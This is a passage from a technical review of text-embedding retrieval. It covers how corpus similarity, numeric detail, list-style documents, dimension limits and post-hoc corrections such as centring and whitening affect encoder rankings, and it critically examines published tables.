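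Cho and Lee measured the similarity and redundancy of each collection. Similarity is the average cosine between passages, computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Redundancy is the percentage of facts that also appear in another passage. To estimate redundancy, they used a language model to split every passage into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense alone. For each of the most useful facts, they collected facts from other passages whose cosine with it was at least 0.5, and a language model decided which were equivalent.

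The list of equivalent facts also makes the scoring fairer, because it lets Cho and Lee accept any passage that contains the relevant fact. Ordinary benchmarks accept only the passage used to write the question, so an encoder loses credit for finding the same fact elsewhere.

GPT-5 then wrote questions that each take one to four facts to answer. An encoder succeeds on a question only if its top ten passages contain all the required facts. The last three columns show success rates in percent.

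| Collection | Redundancy | Average cosine | BM25 | text-embedding-3-large | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 0.088 | 44.2 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| Patents | 49.7% | 0.290 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Finance | 63.2% | 0.351 | 36.1 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Law | 25.1% | 0.407 | 27.8 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

Retrieval gets steadily worse as similarity rises, but it has no consistent relationship with redundancy. The legal collection has less than half the redundancy of the financial one, yet it scores lower. Cho and Lee conclude that similarity makes retrieval harder because near-duplicates are confused with each other, while redundancy can help by providing more than one correct passage.

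Four collections are too few to establish this, and they differ in much besides similarity. BM25, which uses no embeddings, ranks the three specialised collections in the same order as the encoders do, so at least some of the difficulty must lie in the texts or questions themselves. The encoders' lead over BM25 also grows as similarity rises across these three collections, when it should shrink if crowded vectors were the main problem. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the lead is 7.5 points on patents, 11.3 on finance and 13.7 on law.

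The encoders' lead over BM25 is much larger on Wikipedia, at about 44 points, than on patents. This could mean that specialised text is harder for encoders in particular. But BM25 also did better on patents than on Wikipedia, perhaps because questions about patents repeat more of the source's rare technical terms. That would reduce the encoders' lead even if their vectors were not at fault.

None of the collections forms a narrow cone under text-embedding-3-large. Even the legal collection's average cosine of 0.407 is well below the figures for many encoders on general text. The model still succeeded on only 37 percent of the legal questions, so moderate average similarity does not guarantee good retrieval.

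Success depended heavily on the number of facts in a question. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it fell from 100 percent on one-fact questions to 66.4 percent on four-fact questions for Wikipedia, and from 90.1 to 8.5 percent for finance. The four-fact scores for patents and law were 27.9 and 5.0 percent.

The 90.1 percent success rate is good evidence that an encoder can find individual facts even when the texts in a corpus are fairly similar, although redundancy made some of those facts easier to find. If the encoder found each of the four facts needed for a financial question independently with that probability, it would find all four about 66 percent of the time. It actually found all four 8.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a 54 percent chance per fact under the same assumption.

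Cho and Lee think near-duplicates of one fact fill the top ten and leave no room for the other facts. A single query vector may also lie between several subjects and close to none of them. Counting repeated facts in the top ten would help distinguish these explanations. Cho and Lee acknowledge that some of the longer questions read like lists. Human reviewers rejected 12 of 120 questions that had passed the automatic filter.

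### Sentences that differ only in a number

The cleanest test of a fine distinction changes one detail and keeps the rest of the text fixed. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does this with numbers. In a typical example, the question is who owns over 15 percent of a company. In one answer, Alice owns 20 percent, and in the other, which is otherwise identical, she owns 5 percent. The encoder passes if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question.

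Deng and colleagues based the questions on real financial database queries and used a language model to create matching versions with "above" and "below". The final set has 1,000 questions, balanced between "above" and "below", so an encoder that always picks the larger number scores about 50 percent. They also made 17 other versions of the set with different number formats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 13 encoders on five of the 18 versions.

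| Encoder | Integers 1–999 | One digit | Four digits | Decimals such as 0.8 | Percentages such as 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 50.8 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| finance-embedding | 53.4 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| E5-mistral | 51.5 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 66.5 | 64.8 |
| Fin-E5 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 62.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.7 | 62.5 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
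| NV-Embed-v2 | 52.1 | 62.0 | 49.1 | 74.2 | 66.6 |

The average score across all encoders and formats was 54 percent. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score about three points from 50 percent, so most of the results for ordinary integers are indistinguishable from guessing. Encoders built on large language models did clearly better on short numbers, but almost all of them failed on four-digit numbers.

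The scores have little to do with how crowded an encoder's vectors are. Parupudi found RoBERTa's vectors extremely crowded on general text and MiniLM-L6's hardly crowded at all, yet both encoders score close to chance on this test. Having vectors that point in many directions evidently doesn't ensure that any direction reflects the size of a number.

The problem also affects specialised encoders. Fin-E5, a version of E5-mistral with further training on financial text, scored almost the same as E5-mistral on ordinary integers. Deng and colleagues suspect that training rewards encoders for capturing overall meaning and puts too little weight on details such as numbers. They didn't train an encoder on pairs that differ in a number, so this explanation is untested.

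To pass this test, the encoder has to place "20 percent" closer than "5 percent" to a question about stakes over 15 percent, which requires more than preserving the number. It could give the two answers very different vectors and still fail, because the cosine doesn't reflect which number satisfies the condition. A low score therefore shows that cosine similarity gets the comparison wrong, but doesn't show that the vectors lack the number.

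### One detail in a longer text

In a longer text, the relevant detail may be a small part of what the encoder has to compress. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) argues that a high cosine similarity can then reflect general relatedness while missing the detail that matters. Weller and colleagues designed their LIMIT test for another purpose, but it gives encoders texts of this kind.

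Each document in the LIMIT dataset lists things that an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars. Each query names one thing and asks who likes it. The documents share a format and list fewer than 50 items each, so they are extremely similar to one another, though they contain no specialist vocabulary. The full version has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, each with two correct documents.

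On the full version, encoders struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct documents in their top 100. A small version contains only the 46 documents that answer at least one query. On this version, the best encoder placed fewer than 60 percent of the correct documents in its top two, and no encoder found them all in its top 20, almost half the collection. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents in one prompt.

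BM25 scored almost perfectly because the queries repeat words from the documents. Weller and colleagues then replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by 89 percent and Qwen3-Embedding's by 39 percent. Encoders therefore recognise meaning in this test, but their embeddings don't reliably distinguish one person's list from another's.

Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on similar queries about other items, but the share of correct documents in its top ten rose only from near zero to at most 2.8 percent. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, it learned the answers. Unfamiliar text is therefore an unlikely cause of the poor results. The encoder could memorise particular combinations but did not learn a general way to make every item in a list searchable.

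Dilution through averaging is a plausible reason. Crowding may contribute too, but Weller and colleagues didn't report the average cosine similarity between documents. They varied the number of dimensions instead, and scores rose as it increased.

*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrieval encoders have blind spots for certain entities and that simple classifiers can predict which ones.

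### Missing from the vector, or ignored by cosine

A ranking can fail because the vector lacks the relevant information or because cosine similarity gives that information too little weight, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which. In a minimal sense, the information is nearly always there, because if two texts have different vectors v₁ and v₂, a query vector of v₁ − v₂ scores v₁ above v₂. A more practical test is whether the same kind of difference, such as 5 percent against 20 percent, moves vectors in a consistent way that also works for new texts.

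Probes, which are classifiers trained on embeddings, can test whether fine distinctions survive. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) applied probes to raw vectors from four models in the BERT family. For each sentence, they took the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special first token, and the vector of a random token, then compared the three on 216 tasks in grammar, meaning and reasoning.

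Cosine similarity was a poor guide to what the probes could recover. In Electra and DeBERTa, the averaged vector and the first-token vector of the same sentence were almost at right angles, yet probes did about equally well with either. In RoBERTa, all three vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but probe results differed widely among them.

Two vectors at right angles might hold the same information in different forms. To check, Nastase and Merlo trained a network on one kind of vector to recognise the grammatical structure of sentences, then tested it on the other kinds. They used 4,004 sentences with 14 phrase patterns. The network transferred well for BERT and Electra, so their vectors must encode the structure in much the same way. It failed to learn the task properly with DeBERTa.

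A shared offset could explain this. Suppose 90 percent of the squared length of every averaged vector lies in one fixed direction, and 90 percent of that of every first-token vector lies in another fixed direction at right angles to it. If the remaining components of a sentence's two vectors are identical, the cosine between the vectors is only 0.1, although everything specific to the sentence is the same. Centring each kind of vector separately would test this.

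These results, like those of the invoice study, show that the cosine of raw vectors can miss information that a trained classifier finds. They don't show that this also happens with the numbers or list items that retrieval-trained encoders confuse, because Nastase and Merlo excluded encoders trained for similarity and tested mostly linguistic features, such as whether a phrase is singular or plural.

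In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and, for every query with known answers, calculated a query vector that separates the correct documents from the rest as well as possible. They then compared this ideal vector with the one a real encoder produces.

On nearly all of the 20 datasets, the ideal vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents, even when the document vectors came from DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. The exception was a medical dataset in which a typical query has more than 500 correct documents. Real encoders rarely found more than 50 percent of the correct documents, and often less than 25 percent, even after training on queries from the same dataset.

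The high ceiling shows that the positions of the documents rarely prevent correct retrieval, but not that those positions reflect what the documents are about. If a query has only one correct document, that document's own vector is a perfect query unless another document has the same vector. Random vectors would also do well. With 768 coordinates and 100,000 documents, a query vector that averages ten random document vectors would score those ten above all the others.

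The encoders fail to learn a rule that carries over to new queries. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, a trained version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 98 percent of the correct documents for its training queries and 25 percent for new ones. On LIMIT, it found 100 percent for training queries and 7 percent for new ones, although the new queries had the same 46 documents as answers.

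A multi-vector encoder, which keeps a vector for each token and compares query words with document words individually, reached 99.8 percent on the same new queries. This strongly suggests that compressing each text into one vector causes the difficulty with LIMIT. The result doesn't show whether compression removes the items or only makes them hard to query.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist and still be hard to learn. In their example task, the right documents depend on whether a query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small network can compute this exactly, but a learner with access only to averages over its training data needs exponentially many such averages to do better than chance. They call the task contrived, and the proof shows only that such cases are possible.

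### How dimension limits the possible results

Weller and colleagues prove, for unit vectors, that even an ideal encoder can't return every possible combination of documents if its vectors have too few dimensions. They assume that for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is called the margin.

Two queries that retrieve different sets must then have vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes in d dimensions gives

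number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, an encoder needs at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair and at least 52 to return every possible set of ten. Real encoders may need many more.

To see how many dimensions are needed in practice, Weller and colleagues skipped the encoder and adjusted the query and document vectors directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. For 46 documents, 12 dimensions were enough, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why encoders with 1,024 or more fail the small version of LIMIT. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect other weaknesses in the architecture.

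They also extended the trend from small experiments to larger vectors and estimated that 768 dimensions would be enough for all pairs of about 1.7 million documents. This estimate depends on the training method. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) found that a different loss function succeeded with far fewer dimensions. In theory, five dimensions are enough for all pairs of any number of documents, but the margins may be far too small to use.

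Bangachev and colleagues also prove that when n is much larger than k, the largest achievable margin is about 1/(2√k), regardless of the number of dimensions. An encoder can reach this margin with a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k), which grows slowly as a collection expands. For k = 100, the margin is about 0.05. Weller and colleagues calculate that sets of 100 from a million documents need at least 425 dimensions, but they assume a margin of 0.1, which is impossible in any number of dimensions.

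The limit is more serious for queries that combine conditions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of queries and documents for which single vectors need exponential size to rank every relevant document above the others, while multi-vector encoders need only polynomial size. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, the best single-vector encoders performed poorly and improved only slightly with training.

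This limit is separate from the narrow cone. Adding the same offset to every document vector leaves each query's ranking unchanged, so the offset doesn't affect which sets of documents a query can return. The limit also applies to perfectly isotropic vectors, and centring doesn't remove it.

When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the margin between the lowest-scoring correct document and the highest-scoring wrong one shrinks. This margin can't exceed the distance between the average vector of the correct documents and that of the wrong ones. For at least one set of k documents in a large collection, that distance is no more than about √((1 − ‖μ‖²)/k), where μ is the collection's mean vector and ‖μ‖² is approximately the average cosine between documents. With k = 2, the bound is 0.71 if the mean vector is zero and 0.27 if the average cosine is 0.85. The same sets remain retrievable, but a smaller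 error in the query vector can change the result.

Dominant directions are more closely related to the dimension limit. If 20 of an encoder's 768 directions hold nearly all the variance, the other 748 can still separate documents in principle, but only by tiny margins. When documents must stay separated despite rounding and small changes in wording, the encoder may behave almost as if it had 20 dimensions.

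## Experiments that reshape the vectors without retraining

If crowded vectors cause bad rankings, spreading them out should improve the rankings. Centring, removing the top directions, whitening and flow-based mapping all spread out existing embeddings without labelled examples or changes to the encoder. These methods can change how much each difference between two texts affects their cosine similarity, but they can't add a difference that the embeddings lack.

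### The corrections as algorithms

The linear corrections share their first steps. Take a sample of embeddings and compute its mean μ and its principal directions u₁ to u_D, with variances λ₁ to λ_D. For every embedding x, including the queries, subtract the mean and find the component along each direction:

z_i = u_i · (x − μ)

Then multiply each component by a weight and compare the resulting vectors by cosine. Only the weights differ from one correction to another.

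| Correction | Weight on direction i |
|---|---|
| Centring | 1 for every direction |
| Removing the top m directions | 0 for the first m, 1 for the rest |
| Compression to k directions | 1 for the first k, 0 for the rest |
| Whitening | 1/√λ_i |
| Partial whitening | λ_i^(−γ/2), with γ between 0 and 1 |

Suppose two texts have the components (6, 1) and (6, −1) along directions with variances 36 and 1. With centring alone, their cosine is 35/37, or about 0.95. Removing the first direction gives −1, and keeping only the first direction gives 1. Whitening turns the components into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Which result is right depends on whether the first direction reflects meaning or something irrelevant such as text length, and we can't tell that from the variances.

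Standardisation, a simpler alternative to whitening, subtracts the mean and divides each original coordinate by its standard deviation, but leaves correlations between coordinates in place.

Flow-based mapping replaces the weights with a normalising flow, a neural network f that can also run backwards. Training adjusts f to maximise the average of

log p(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where p is a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The first term rewards outputs near the origin, and the second stops the network from shrinking everything to a point. The encoder stays fixed. If f may only shift, rotate and stretch the space, the best solution is whitening, so a flow is a form of whitening that can also bend the space.

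### Early gains, and a challenge from clustering

Mu and Viswanath's success with older word vectors led researchers to try similar corrections on BERT. BERT-flow appeared in 2020, and two papers on whitening followed in 2021. Gao, Yao and Chen compared these methods in their SimCSE paper. Raw BERT vectors had an average Spearman correlation of 56.70 on seven similarity tests, which BERT-flow raised to 66.55 and whitening to 66.28. SimCSE's contrastive training on unlabelled sentences reached 76.25, so each correction achieved about half its gain. BERT-flow's nonlinear transformation evidently added very little to what whitening achieved with a linear one.

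These tests all measured the similarity of general sentences. *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023) instead applied several transformations to text embeddings and measured how well the results clustered. Anisotropy had only a limited effect. This isn't surprising, because centring doesn't change straight-line distances, so it can't affect clustering based on them. Large differences between groups of texts also often produce the directions with the most variance, so removing those directions can delete the information that separates the groups.

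### Nineteen encoders and nineteen measures

Parupudi's study of 19 encoders is the broadest test of removing top directions. It began as a comparison of cosine with 18 other training-free ways to score two vectors. It used seven datasets of short general texts, three for graded similarity, two for paraphrase and two for logical inference.

On the ten encoders with well-spread variance, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in Spearman correlation. On the nine crowded encoders, in which one coordinate holds more than 1 percent of the variance, the margin was 0.055. The most successful measure, which gained 0.053 over cosine, ranks the coordinates of each vector by size and correlates the two rankings, so a very large coordinate counts only as the highest rank. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences without squaring them, gained 0.028. The raw dot product did worst,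 0.152 below cosine.

An encoder's geometry predicted these gains better than its training did. The alternatives helped E5-Mistral, which is trained for retrieval but has crowded vectors, and did nothing for multilingual BERT, a raw model with well-spread variance. Across all the encoders, the largest coordinate's share of the variance correlated linearly with the gain at 0.95 (0.91 without GPT-2), compared with 0.69 for the average cosine of random pairs. A dominant coordinate thus seems to harm cosine more than a shared offset does.

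Parupudi then removed the top principal directions and scored the pairs again. On the crowded encoders, removing one direction raised cosine's mean Spearman correlation from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. The advantage of the best alternative measure shrank by 38 percent with one direction removed, 76 percent with five and 87 percent with ten. On the well-spread encoders, removing ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so their top directions must have contained useful information.

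Removing ten directions helped the crowded encoders more than changing the measure did, but it closed only about a third of the gap to the well-spread encoders, which averaged 0.602. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as what the encoders learned in training.

As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions instead. The alternatives' advantage over cosine fell by only 10 percent, from 0.055 to 0.049, and for GPT-2 it rose from 0.148 to 0.21. Deleting just any ten directions therefore doesn't have the same effect. But ten random directions out of 768 hold only about 1.3 percent of the variance on average, while GPT-2's top ten hold most of it, so the control can't separate the effect of those particular directions from the effect of removing so much variance. The published control figures also report the alternatives' advantage rather than cosine's own score.

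### Centring and whitening on recent encoders

In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) tested centring by itself on MMTEB, a multilingual extension of MTEB. They tried several corrections on five retrieval-trained encoders, estimating each encoder's mean from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. They rescaled all the corrected vectors to length 1. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

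| Encoder | Length of mean | Mean subtracted | Mean direction removed | Top direction removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

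Removing the mean direction deletes each embedding's component along μ, instead of subtracting the same vector from every embedding. Ren and colleagues tested this on 38 encoders. Classification clearly improved for 29 of them and clearly worsened for none. Retrieval improved for 22 and worsened for four, but five encoders from the Snowflake family accounted for about four-fifths of the total retrieval effect. They also added encoders with long mean vectors after early results suggested that these would benefit, so the counts don't represent encoders in general.

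The classification gains may come from rescaling the vectors after centring, rather than from centring itself. When Ren and colleagues subtracted the mean without rescaling, scores changed by only −0.14 to +0.07 points. Rescaling doesn't affect cosine, which ignores length, so most of the gain in the table must come from tasks where length matters. About half of the tasks are classification. A linear classifier can offset a shift of all the vectors by adjusting its constant term, but if it penalises large weights, as logistic regression usually does, longer vectors weaken the penalty. With a mean of length 0.85, a typical centred vector has length 0.53, and rescaling nearly doubles it.

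This would also explain why encoders with longer mean vectors gained more in classification (correlation 0.72). A simple test would be to multiply all the centred vectors by the same constant, without rescaling each one separately.

Whitening hurt all five encoders. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2026) found a likely reason in *Spectral Tempering for Embedding Compression in Dense Passage Retrieval*. They kept only the top k directions, then compared plain compression (γ = 0) with whitening (γ = 1). The table shows the NDCG@10 scores (×100) for both methods on FiQA, a set of finance questions.

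| Encoder | Full embedding | Compressed, k = 768 | Whitened, k = 768 | Compressed, k = 64 | Whitened, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 63.7 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 52.8 |
| Jina-v4 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 36.8 |
| GTE-7B | 61.8 | 62.3 | 58.5 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

Whitening did much worse than compression with 768 directions, but the two were close with 64, and whitening was ahead for GTE-7B. Li and colleagues explain that directions with little variance contain mostly noise, which whitening magnifies until it counts as much as everything else. Keeping only 64 directions discards most of that noise before whitening.

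FiQA has more than 57,000 documents, so the shortage of data that undermined Mikkelsen's clinical whitening trial can't explain these losses. More documents make the variance estimates more accurate, but whitening still gives the weakest directions the same weight as the strongest. On FEVER, however, which tests finding evidence for factual claims, whitening raised GTE-7B's score from 95.2 to 95.5.

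Li and colleagues set the strength γ according to how much noise remains. They take the average variance of the last tenth of the directions as the noise level, n, and define the signal at direction k as (λ_k − n)/n. They then divide that signal by its value at the bend of the curve to get γ, which is capped at 1. With 768 directions, this gave 64.0, 47.2 and 62.5 on the finance questions, roughly matching the full embeddings.

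*Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) also reports that whitening helps with anisotropic embeddings but has little effect on encoders already trained for dot-product similarity.

### Telecom, health and science questions

The most direct comparison of correction with retraining on specialised text comes from Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Domain Adapted Sentence Embeddings for Document Retrieval*. The team, from the telecom company Ericsson, used 981 test questions about telecom standards, 500 about medical research and 884 about school science. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the five most similar sentences. The telecom results, in percent, were:

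| Encoder | Unchanged | Standardised | Whitened | Top directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large | 66.9 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 68.4 |
| bge-large, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 82.7 | 82.0 | 78.8 |
| llm-embedder | 70.1 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| llm-embedder, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 79.1 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 69.3 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 76.0 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
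| MiniLM-L6 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 62.2 |

Fine-tuning on 4,186 telecom questions, with right and wrong answers, raised bge-large's accuracy by almost 15 points. No correction raised the accuracy of any of these encoders by more than 1.6 points. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy in 29 of the study's 30 combinations of encoder and subject; the exception was unmodified bge-large on telecom. On the health and science questions, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.6 points.

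Roychowdhury and colleagues further trained the encoders on telecom text without questions and answers, by having them fill in hidden words. Accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.6 percent for bge-large and from 70.1 to 57.1 percent for llm-embedder. This matches the clinical results, in which BioBERT's exposure to medical text didn't make up for its lack of retrieval training.

The accuracies are averages over 500 random samples of 100 questions each, and the samples for unmodified bge-large mostly fell between 58.5 and 75.5 percent. Whitening's loss of 1.8 points could easily be chance, even allowing for the larger full test set, but the gain from fine-tuning could not. Roychowdhury and colleagues also stress that fine-tuning makes an encoder's accuracy less variable, but this is mostly because sampled accuracy varies less the further it is above 50 percent. For samples of 100 questions, the expected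 range is about 18 points wide at 67 percent accuracy and 15 at 82 percent, close to the 17 and 14 that they observed.

It is unclear which transformation produced which column. Full whitening should bring IsoScore close to 100 on the paper's scale, but llm-embedder's score on telecom went from 14.5 to 13.9 after "whitening" and to 96.8 after "standardising". Most of the other encoders show the same pattern. The researchers may have swapped the two labels or used an incomplete form of whitening. If they swapped the labels, ada-002 lost nearly seven points from true whitening, which is closer to the losses on finance questions. Under either explanation, whitening did not help the unmodified encoders on telecom questions.

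Isotropy had almost no relation to accuracy. Accuracy's correlation with IsoScore was 0.05 for telecom, 0.01 for science and −0.04 for health, and its correlations with an older isotropy measure ranged from −0.26 to 0.01. Roychowdhury and colleagues conclude that isotropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good retrieval. They also say that fine-tuning improves isotropy, but their figures support this only for telecom. Fine-tuning raised bge-large's IsoScore from 27.8 to 40.6 on telecom, but lowered it from 83.0 to 73.9 on science and from 79.2 to 72.3 on health, while accuracy improved on all three.

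In place of isotropy, the study proposes two measures of overlap between score distributions. Take the similarities between all the questions and their five retrieved sentences, and set a cut-off θ at a chosen percentile of these scores. Then

correct overlap = share of correct question–answer pairs with similarity above θ

random overlap = share of random question–sentence pairs with similarity above θ

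For bge-large on telecom, fine-tuning raised the correct overlap from 88.0 to 92.0 percent and cut the random overlap from 4.8 to 0.2 percent. Correct overlap correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88 on telecom, 0.84 on science and 0.96 on health), while random overlap hardly correlated with it. The strong correlation arises partly because the score of every right answer that the encoder retrieves is among the scores that determine θ. Calculating the correct overlap also requires the right answers, which can be used to measure accuracy directly.

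Fine-tuning made the encoders perform worse on general text. Roychowdhury and colleagues tested the adapted encoders on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The table shows top-five accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Before fine-tuning | After telecom | After science | After health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large | 87.7 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| llm-embedder | 86.7 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 83.5 |

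One version of llm-embedder, trained to fill in hidden words in telecom text before fine-tuning, avoided the loss and scored 87.3 on SQuAD, but bge-large scored 74.2 after the same procedure. The loss may not matter for a system that only searches telecom documents, but it could offset part of the gain for one that also answers general questions.

### Fitting the directions to the queries

In *More Than Efficiency*, Zuo and Khashabi (2026) computed the mean and principal directions from a dataset's queries, without using the answers. They kept the top directions, discarded the tenth with the least variance, and applied the same transformation to queries and documents. Across nine retrieval-trained encoders and 14 datasets, they report better NDCG@10 in 95 of 126 combinations (75.4 percent), although the successes they list for each dataset add up to 99. Fitting the directions to queries and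 documents together improved only 71 combinations.

The two approaches are compatible if top directions are mostly noise in crowded raw models but mostly useful in retrieval-trained encoders. Parupudi found that retrieval-trained encoders lose accuracy when their top directions are removed, as did Roychowdhury and colleagues.

Percentage gains on the SpartQA dataset are misleading because the encoders' starting scores were so low. The dataset contains puzzles about the positions of coloured shapes, and the answer options from all the puzzles form a single pool of 1,592 very similar texts. One encoder improved by 1,954 percent, but its score rose only from about 0.2 to 4.5 out of 100. The nine encoders started between 0.2 and 7.8 and ended between 4.5 and 21.9. It is encouraging that all of them improved on such similar texts, but they still failed on most of the puzzles.

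Excluding SpartQA, the median change over the remaining 117 combinations is a relative gain of 1.8 percent. A few gains are large, such as MiniLM's rise from 34.1 to 47.8 on Danish news and Sentence-T5's from 63.0 to 87.3 on code search. On Apps, a dataset of programming problems, six of the nine encoders got worse, four of them by more than 10 percent.

Zuo and Khashabi fitted the directions to two-thirds of the queries and tested on the rest. The gains were much the same, so the method doesn't depend on seeing the test queries. As a control, they also deleted a random tenth of the coordinates, which helped in only 27 of 126 combinations. But they didn't centre the vectors in this control, so centring, which is part of the main method, may have produced that method's gains.

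Centring probably accounts for much of the improvement. The queries barely vary along the discarded directions, so a centred query has almost no component along them. Dropping these directions therefore barely changes its dot product with any document, and affects the cosine mainly by changing the documents' lengths. Subtracting the mean query has a more direct effect, because it removes the advantage that hubs have across those queries. A mean fitted to queries and documents together corrects for this less exactly, especially when there are many more documents than queries. That could explain why fitting to the queries alone worked better.

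Ren and colleagues measured small gains, but they used a mean from Wikipedia rather than from the queries, so their results don't show how much subtracting the query mean alone would help. Settling that would require an experiment that subtracts the query mean and keeps every direction. Zuo and Khashabi don't report this as a separate condition.

Another of their results fits the same explanation. They tested whether the method helps more in unfamiliar domains, measuring familiarity as the average cosine between a query and its paraphrases. For three encoders, the gain was larger in the more familiar domains, and for the others there was no significant relation. But a shared offset also raises the cosine between paraphrases, so the "familiar" domains may have been the most crowded ones, where centring has the most to correct.

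Specialised datasets with few queries gave mixed results. On a search of Indian legal statutes with 50 queries, every encoder improved, by 19 to 111 percent. On chemistry questions with 27 queries, eight of the nine encoders got worse, by up to 25 percent. Fifty centred queries span at most 49 directions, so with so few queries the method discards far more than a tenth of the embedding. The researchers also tested the method on the same queries they had fitted it to. On FiQA, which has 648 queries, changes ranged from −2.2 to +2.5 percent.

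Zuo and Khashabi also compared the method with GPL, which fine-tunes an encoder on queries written by a language model. With Tas-B, an older encoder, the projection nearly matched GPL on scientific papers (12.1 against 13.4 percent) and FiQA (14.3 against 14.6 percent). It did much worse than GPL on counterarguments (10.3 against 29.8 percent) and medical documents (1.9 against 8.1 percent).

Wider gaps between scores don't guarantee a better ranking. With Sentence-T5 on FeedbackQA, a set of questions about public services, the projection changed the scores as follows:

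| | Relevant documents: mean (standard deviation) | Similar but wrong documents: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.836 (0.046) | 0.692 (0.055) |
| After | 0.470 (0.140) | 0.004 (0.124) |

The gap between the right and wrong documents' scores grew from 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations of the wrong documents' scores, yet NDCG@10 fell by 2.4 percent. The right document moved up for 119 queries and down for 179. Zuo and Khashabi attribute the drop to a larger overlap between the two groups of scores, but the groups are farther apart relative to their spread than before. The mismatch more likely arises because these figures pool all the queries, whereas a ranking depends on the scores within each query. The standardised margin also pools the queries, so it has the same weakness.

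### Deleting dimensions at random

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, found that deleting half of an embedding's coordinates usually doesn't do serious damage. This suggests that encoders don't use their space efficiently. They tested six retrieval-trained encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. The table shows the percentage of the original retrieval score that remained after they halved the embeddings, either at random or by keeping the top half of the principal directions.

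| Encoder | Random half | Top principal directions |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 |

For Contriever and E5-large, keeping only the principal directions did worse than deleting dimensions at random, perhaps because the directions were fitted to 20,000 general sentences instead of the collections being searched. Directions along which general text varies little may matter a great deal in a specialised collection.

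Anisotropy doesn't seem to explain why removing half of an embedding's dimensions does so little harm. Takeshita and colleagues trained BERT and T5 contrastively and saved versions during training. The later versions of T5 were less anisotropic and retrieved better, but halving their embeddings lowered their scores by about the same fraction as it did for earlier versions.

A simpler explanation is that a random half of the coordinates gives a good estimate of the full dot product if all D contribute about equally. When two documents are a distance δ apart, the error in the difference between their scores is roughly δ/√D, or about 3 percent of that distance for 1,024 coordinates. Because the error shrinks as the documents get closer, deleting random coordinates shouldn't be especially harmful on a homogeneous corpus, unless the right document's score is higher by only a tiny fraction of the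 distance.

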